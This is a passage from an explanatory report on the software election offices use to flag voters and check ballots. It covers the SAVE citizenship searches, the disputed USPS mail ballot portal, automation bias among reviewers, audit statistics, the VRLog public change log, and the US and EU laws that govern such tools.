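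The government says the work is worthwhile. White House spokesperson Abigail Jackson told ProPublica that Trump wants Americans to have "full confidence" in elections and wants voter rolls free of errors and noncitizens. A DHS spokesperson confirmed that the agency had compared public voter data with records of "known illegal aliens" and called this "an easy step to secure our elections".

Noncitizen voting is a crime, so investigating credible leads is proper. But officials ignored their own experts' warnings about how the search would fail and then used its scale to support a political claim, which is stronger evidence of misuse than the search itself.

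### How raw flags become claims of fraud

A program can produce a count of flagged voters within hours, but checking them takes months. An official who wants publicity can announce that count and leave the checking until later. During early voting in 2025, Texas announced how many voters it had flagged as potential noncitizens using SAVE. It did not report until the following September that more than a fifth of them were citizens.

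People often exaggerate what a flag means as they repeat it. Someone flagged as a "potential noncitizen" is described as a noncitizen, then as a noncitizen who voted, then as someone who voted illegally for the other party. Each of these claims needs its own evidence beyond the original flag.

People can mislead others even with a correct number. In July 2026, New Jersey disclosed that 6,600 noncitizens had been registered to vote because of a mistake involving its motor vehicle agency. Fewer than 400 of them had voted, so someone who reported 6,600 illegal votes would exaggerate the number more than sixteenfold.

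In July, DHS claimed to have found more than 250,000 noncitizens on four states' voter rolls, but it did not explain its method. It later admitted that the number was inflated. All four states had Democratic leaders. That choice of states would have made the claim politically useful even if everyone DHS flagged had been a noncitizen, because readers could not compare the total with one from Republican states.

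Singh (2026) warns in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* that such claims erode trust in elections and threaten individual voters. They can also lead to new investigations. ProPublica found that activists' claims about Fulton County were instrumental in the FBI's seizure of the ballots, though an independent monitor and the nonprofit States United had concluded that those claims were false. Supporters can then point to the investigation as a sign that the claims were serious.

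Five weeks before Election Day, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the search for noncitizens had not produced purges large enough to meaningfully affect the midterms. So far in the United States, it is better documented that these searches have led to false claims than that they have changed election outcomes.

### Ignoring valid flags

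Officials can also misuse the tools by ignoring real problems. They can skip a search where their own party is strong, leave out the best data, set a threshold that flags almost nobody, or withhold the results until after an election. They can also demand so much proof of ineligibility that no registration qualifies for removal.

Selective leniency helps a party more in signature checks than in voter roll maintenance, because every forged signature that a lenient reviewer accepts adds a vote. A county could therefore help one party by reviewing signatures loosely in that party's strongest neighborhoods and strictly elsewhere, while using the same software everywhere.

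Activists similarly accused Fulton County officials of "willfully" ignoring signature checks in 2020. The monitor and States United rejected this claim in their reviews. Richards makes a milder complaint about the county boards that dismissed EagleAI challenges, saying, "They just denied it."

A board that dismisses thousands of challenges at once will probably dismiss a few valid ones, but the poor quality of the challenge lists is partly to blame. If 200 of 10,000 challenges are valid, a clerk has to check about 50, on average, to find each real problem, and an office with an election to run may reasonably decide to check none. An official who wanted to hide ineligible registrations could also use the list's many errors as a good excuse for ignoring it.

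New Jersey, by contrast, disclosed its 6,600 mistaken registrations less than four months before the midterms, even though the news was embarrassing and came amid Trump's claims about noncitizen voters. If the state had kept quiet, outsiders would have struggled to find out. When officials ignore a valid flag, there may be no trace of it outside the office, whereas a voter who is wrongly flagged at least gets a letter and can object.

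## Rules, tests and records that keep the tools in check

Losing a registration harms a voter just as much whether the cause is an honest mistake or a rigged search, and most safeguards protect against both. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) calls for bias testing, error-rate monitoring, human review and regular audits of software that maintains voter rolls or checks signatures. To act on that advice, an election office has to decide how large a test must be, who can overrule the software and what counts as an error.

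### Before the office uses the software

An office should first write down which law allows the search, which voters and records the search covers, and what staff may do when the program flags a voter. A partisan official could skew any of these choices, so the office should settle them before anyone knows whom the program will flag.

Brookings recommends that vendors demonstrate their products on state and local voter data and disclose the data they used to design them. The most useful records for testing are those for which the office already knows the correct answer. Texas, for example, could have first run its citizenship search on a few thousand naturalized citizens who had shown proof of citizenship when they got their licenses. Nearly every flag in that group would have been false.

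The test has to be large enough to compare groups. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of eligible voters in one group and 2% in another. If the office tested 500 eligible voters from each group, it would expect five false flags in the first and ten in the second, a gap that chance often produces. It would need about 2,300 voters from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

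The office can then release the software in stages. First, staff work as before while the program saves its flags to a file that nobody acts on. If the flags prove accurate enough, one county uses them, and later the whole state does. Each stage needs a stopping rule, such as a pause if more than 5% of the first 300 flags prove false. At the error rate Texas eventually found, about 66 of the first 300 would have been false, and the state could have stopped before writing to the other 2,400 people.

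The office should also publish its threshold before the search and explain any later change. In India, outsiders could not tell when each limit on family age gaps applied.

### The Postal Service's ballot portal

In 2026 the United States Postal Service (USPS) built a system that could have kept mail ballots from reaching voters, and a whistleblower alleged that USPS had barely tested it. The system matched barcodes by a fixed rule, without machine learning.

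USPS's final rule, *Ballot Mail For Federal Elections* (2026), grew out of an executive order that President Trump signed in March. It took effect immediately in August so that its system for checking ballot mail could be ready for the November election. State officials would upload to an online portal a list of everyone due to receive a mail ballot, with each ballot's barcode. Software would compare the barcodes in each shipment with that list. If they all matched, officials could bring in the ballots, and postal clerks would scan a sample before accepting them.

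Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, released the whistleblower's account, which contains allegations rather than findings. The whistleblower alleges that the system was tested for less than a week, compared with 47 working days for another postal software project. According to the account, developers had no clear written requirements and were still receiving new ones on August 21, 11 days before the planned launch. The system was supposed to have a single off switch, but two teams each built one, so turning the system off required both.

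The account also describes a zero-failure rule. If one sampled barcode failed, USPS would refuse the whole batch, and the state would have to fix the problem and start again. The table combines the planned sample sizes with three hypothetical failure rates to show how many batches clerks would turn away.

| Ballots in the batch | Barcodes scanned | 1 scan in 10,000 fails | 1 in 1,000 fails | 1 in 100 fails |
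|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 1,000 | 15 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 350 | 3% | 30% | 97% |
| Over 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 33% | 98% |

Even a scanner that works 99.9% of the time would cause clerks to reject about a third of the largest batches. Fewer would be rejected if clerks could rescan a barcode, but it is unclear from the account whether they can. USPS declined to publish an expected rejection rate. The whistleblower's lawyers say one of USPS's existing checks on bulk mail allows a 20% failure rate.

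Some of the criticism went further than the evidence. Blumenthal suggested that a voter's name change could stop a batch of 10,000 ballots, but the whistleblower describes a comparison of barcodes, which a name change alone would not affect. The senator also called the system a "designed malfunction" (Nissenbaum, 2026, *USPS whistleblower says rushed new mail ballot systems could disenfranchise voters*). The allegations, if true, are good evidence that the system was rushed, but only weak evidence that anyone meant it to fail.

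USPS (2026) replied that its work had always complied with court orders, that it was finishing the portal for voluntary use and that it was not carrying out the checks. The reply did not mention the length of the testing or the zero-failure rule. The whistleblower disputes the claim about court orders, alleging that work resumed in late July while an injunction was in force.

The portal then missed its launch date. USPS had told a judge to expect it in the week of September 6, but it had not launched by September 11, according to Knutson (2026) in *The U.S. Postal Service said it would launch its mail ballot portal*.

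On September 4, a federal judge in Boston barred USPS from refusing ballots under its mail ballot rule. An appeals court left that order in place, warning of "chaos and widespread disenfranchisement", according to Law360's *1st Circ. Keeps USPS Ballot Mail Rule Blocked For Midterms*. On September 13, a judge in Washington blocked the entire rule. The Boston order had still allowed states to comply voluntarily, according to *Federal Court Blocks Trump’s Postal Service Mail Ballot Rule in Its Entirety* (2026) by Elias Law, the firm representing the Democratic plaintiffs.

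The Supreme Court refused on September 14 to lift the Boston order, so election offices could mail ballots as planned, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court lifts a cloud over midterms* (2026). The order ran through Election Day, according to the ACLU's *U.S. Supreme Court Blocks Postal Service From Restricting Mail Ballots* (2026), so USPS could not use the checks to hold back ballots in the midterms.

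The system could still return for 2028. Hutzler (2026) reports in *After Supreme Court rebuff, Trump’s anti-mail voting rule enters next fight* that the lawsuits continue and that Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw "at least a fair prospect" that the rule is lawful. The rulings depended mainly on whether USPS had the power to issue the rule, so the dispute over testing remains unsettled. USPS could help settle it by sending batches of empty test envelopes through the whole process and publishing the share that clerks reject.

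### While staff decide individual cases

The software may flag a voter but should not remove a registration or reject a ballot. Signature-matching software that can accept envelopes but not reject them already follows this rule. The postal portal would have broken it, because a failed match stopped the ballots before anyone considered whether the voters were eligible.

Before acting on a flag, staff need independent evidence, meaning a record that would not be wrong for the same reason as the one that led to the flag. If Dana Reed got her driver's license before she became a citizen, her license and Social Security files could both still list her as a noncitizen, so a match between them would prove little. A passport record would be much better evidence.

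The choice of second source greatly affects how many false flags remain. Suppose 500 of 1,000 flagged voters are eligible. If the second source clears 90% of the eligible voters and nobody else, 550 flags remain and 9% of them are false. If it shares most of the first source's errors and clears only 10% of the eligible voters, 950 flags remain and 47% of them are false.

Two people from different parties should then agree before the office acts against a voter. In Colorado, if an election judge thinks a signature does not match, two others from different parties compare it, and the county questions the ballot only if both find that it does not match. Either party can therefore stop the other from rejecting valid ballots. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of genuine signatures and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly reject only one genuine signature in 2,500. In practice, the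 same blurry reference signature can mislead both, so the improvement is smaller.

If both reviewers uphold a flag, the voter needs a notice that identifies the record that led to the flag, explains what evidence would clear it and gives a realistic deadline. The postal rule provided only that officials who challenged a rejection would "be informed of the escalation procedures", which gave voters no information they could act on.

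### Reviewers who defer to the software

Brookings advises election offices to keep people "in the loop" whenever they use AI. But people often accept a program's answer even when they could see that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced got 46%.

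Adding a second reviewer may not catch more of a tool's errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs with individuals in a flight simulation. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the computer or to miss a problem it did not report. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. Reviewers from opposing parties have more reason to challenge each other than the pairs in the experiment did, but an office should not rely on two-party review alone.

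Asking people to think before they see the tool's answer seems to help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that did this, for example by having people decide for themselves first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the program's reasoning did, although people liked them less.

None of these experiments involved election workers, but their results support hiding a signature's score until reviewers have recorded their own decision. Mixing in envelopes known to be genuine would also let the office measure how often reviewers wrongly reject a signature. If they reject 10 of 200 such envelopes, their error rate is about 5%, probably between 2% and 9%. This rate is more informative than how often reviewers agree with the software, since high agreement could mean either that the software is good or that nobody is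 checking it.

Reviewers also need more time than the officers in West Bengal, who had seconds for each notice. Clearing a flag should take no more paperwork than upholding it. If reviewers have to write an explanation only when they disagree with the software, a tired reviewer has a reason to agree with it.

### What to record for each decision

An outsider can check a decision only if the office records how it was made. The table shows a possible record for Dana Reed, whom the software has flagged as having moved.

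| Item | Invented entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and date | Voter roll, March 1, 2027; license file, January 15, 2027 | Whether the data was out of date |
| Software version | 4.2 | Whether the same program gives the same result |
| Score | 91 | How close the case was to the threshold |
| Threshold | 90, set February 10 | Whether someone changed it after seeing the results |
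| Reviewers | Staff codes 14 and 27, from different parties | Whether some reviewers are much stricter than others |
| Reason | New address is a post office box | Whether the evidence supports the decision |
| Outcome | Flag cleared March 9 | How often flags are false |

Federal law already requires states to keep some list-maintenance records for two years, but a list of names and replies is not enough to rerun the software's search. The election office should also archive the data and the program itself, because the program's version number is of little use without them. It should keep records of flags that were cleared as well as those that led to removals, because a file containing only removals would leave out many of the software's mistakes.

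### A public log of changes to the voter roll

Decision records are much less useful if someone can rewrite them without being noticed. *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (Fábrega, Cable and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public log called VRLog that would expose changes to a voter roll. The paper cites credible reports that Russian and Iranian groups broke into state registration databases around the 2016 and 2020 elections, though there is no evidence that anyone has altered American voter records on a large scale.

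The office would keep its existing database. Whenever it added, changed or removed a registration, software would also add an entry to the log under a random-looking identifier, with private details encrypted. Each entry would include the time, the type of change and a digital signature traceable to the employee or machine responsible. Every hour or day, the office would publish a short code calculated from the whole log. If anyone later altered an entry, the log would no longer match the published code.

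| Who checks | What they can detect |
|---|---|
| A voter | A change to her own registration, and when it happened |
| An outside group that receives voter data | Data that differs from what the voter would see |
| The public | An unusual number of changes, or a rewritten log |
| Election officials | Changes that nobody authorized |

The encryption also prevents an office from making one entry read differently to different people. Officials could not, for example, show Reed a valid registration and then show an auditor a version in which she had moved away.

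The public could see patterns in the log without seeing voters' names. If an office removed 3,000 registrations in one afternoon, 80 days before a federal election, the log would show the number and the date. Journalists could then ask whether the removals complied with the 90-day limit on systematic removals.

Detection depends on people checking. At least one honest auditor must verify each update of the log, and voters must look at their own histories. If someone secretly alters 50 registrations and 1% of voters check theirs, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 affected voters will check. With 3,000 altered registrations, somebody would almost certainly notice.

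VRLog cannot prevent or reverse a bad change, and it cannot show whether a change was justified. If a clerk cancels Reed's registration because of a false flag, the log records the cancellation. It would therefore protect more against secret tampering than against the announced purges that have caused most of the documented harm.

Fábrega and colleagues estimate that VRLog would cost about $160 a month to run on rented servers, and conclude that it could handle the largest state's roll. The estimate excludes storage for the log, which grows with every change, and the staff time needed to connect VRLog to existing systems and answer voters' questions. The prototype also relies on an old version of a software library, whose developers removed a necessary component in 2021 because of performance problems. The researchers had not yet tried VRLog in an election office.

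An extension would let two states look for duplicate registrations without showing each other their private data, but it would roughly double the storage the log needs. The researchers cite commercial tools of this kind whose reported matches are correct at least 90% of the time. Up to one match in ten could be false, so staff would have to check matches as carefully as any other flag.

### Auditing the flags and the voters not flagged

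After a search, the office should draw flags at random and have people who did not make the original decisions investigate each one. If *k* of *n* sampled flags are false, the estimated error rate *p* is *k*/*n*, and the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 66 of 300 flags are false, the estimate is 22%, give or take about 5 percentage points.

That formula fails when the sample contains no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The office can instead calculate the error rate that would leave a 5% chance of drawing 300 correct flags in a row. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 1%, so the office can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. To make the same statement about each of four groups of voters, it would need 300 flags from each group.

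All this assumes that staff can find out whether each flagged person in the sample is eligible, which they rarely can when voters do not reply. Suppose they find that 66 of the 300 people are eligible and 90 are not, while the other 144 never reply.

| How the office treats the 144 unanswered notices | False-flag rate |
|---|---:|
| Counts them all as correct flags | 22% |
| Leaves them out | 42% |
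| Counts them all as false flags | 70% |

The true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 22% to 70%. Eligible voters often fail to reply, as in Wisconsin, so a missing reply is poor evidence that a flag was right.

The office can narrow the range by choosing 50 of the 144 at random and trying much harder to reach them, with phone calls, visits and searches of other records. If 20 of the 50 turn out to be eligible, about 58 of the 144 probably are, which brings the overall estimate to 41%.

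The office also needs to check voters the software did not flag, or it will never learn what the software misses. A random sample works less well here because real problems are rare. If 300 randomly chosen unflagged registrations contain no errors, the rate of missed cases is probably below 1%, but on a roll of one million that could still mean nearly 10,000 missed cases. To show that there are probably fewer than 100, the office would need an error-free sample of about 30,000.

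A more practical approach is to add a larger sample of cases that the software almost flagged, where missed cases are most likely. Staff can also plant known problems in a test copy of the roll, such as registrations of people who have died. If the software finds 90 of 100 planted problems, it misses about 10%, give or take 6 points.

Within a fixed time, the office should publish how many flags were correct, how many were false and how many cases remain unresolved. Panditharatne and colleagues also propose a system for officials and others to report harm from AI in elections, which could warn other offices that use the same product.

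After a bad result, the office should correct the whole list, not just the sample. In Texas, correcting only the 66 or so false flags in a sample of 300 would have left more than 500 others uncorrected. The office should therefore restore everyone it removed without independent evidence. Texas eventually restored voters without making them apply again, and other offices should do the same. Rejected ballots are more urgent because staff need to sample those envelopes while voters can still cure them and before officials certify the result.

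### How much to publish

Publishing thresholds and records helps outsiders find mistakes, but it can also expose voters or help someone cheat. The risk depends on the tool. A voter gains little by knowing how a program measures the difference between two addresses, but a forger with a copy of signature-matching software could practice until a signature passed. An office could publish the software's threshold and error rates while giving only independent testers access to the software itself.

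If even the threshold is sensitive, the office could file it with a court or a bipartisan board before the search and publish it after the election. That way, officials could not change it unnoticed after seeing whom it affected.

Full decision records contain birth dates, signatures and sometimes the addresses of people hiding from an abuser. Tools such as ELLY also use public voter data, and wrongly flag more voters as a result. A sensible approach would be to give each voter her own record, auditors a random sample under a duty of confidentiality, and the public only totals. Even totals could identify a voter if they are broken down by group and she is the only flagged voter from her group in the precinct.

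VRLog's encryption solves part of this problem, but the timing of changes would remain public. If a small county made only one change in an hour, a neighbor who knew that Reed had visited the election office could guess which entry was hers. Less frequent updates would protect her better but delay the discovery of tampering.

### What the law covers

American law regulates the machines that count votes more closely than the software used to decide whose votes are counted. Federal certification applies to voting systems, the equipment used to prepare, cast and count ballots. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission has also tried out voluntary standards for electronic poll books. Voting-system certification does not cover list-matching or signature-matching software, and no federal law sets a maximum error rate for either.

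The National Voter Registration Act limits removals from the voter rolls whatever tool an office uses, but it does not require a test of the software. An older law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, is a useful model. It generally requires agencies that compare records for federal benefit programs to verify a mismatch independently and notify the person before cutting off a benefit. That law does not cover voter rolls, so a person can have a clearer right to a second check before losing a benefit than before losing a registration.

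Some states have stronger rules for signatures. California, like Colorado, allows signature-matching software but requires officials to examine a signature themselves before rejecting it. State laws about AI in elections mostly address deceptive images, audio and video in campaigns. Broader AI laws may not cover election offices either. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, covered important decisions about jobs, housing, lending and essential government services, but did not mention voting.

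Panditharatne and colleagues want Congress and the states to regulate uses of AI in election administration that affect people's rights, and to require audits of tools that identify possibly ineligible voters or verify identity. Lawmakers who follow this advice should define the tools by their effects, because a law that applied only to AI could easily leave out SAVE, Crosscheck and the family checks in India, which relied on data matching or fixed rules.

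The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A program that looks for duplicate registrations or compares signatures has a different purpose, so it would normally fall outside that category even if its mistakes changed the result. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Software that searches for duplicate voters by comparing faces might fall under a separate category for biometric identification, but that category exempts systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity.

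The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most of its high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for the listed uses, including elections, to as late as December 2, 2027. The delay would matter little to most election offices, because the Act's definition of high-risk uses would not cover their tools.

European voters may get more help from an older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, though national law can allow exceptions with safeguards. This right applies whether the software uses fixed rules or machine learning. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.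 By the same reasoning, an election office could not comply by having a clerk approve every flag without looking at the evidence.
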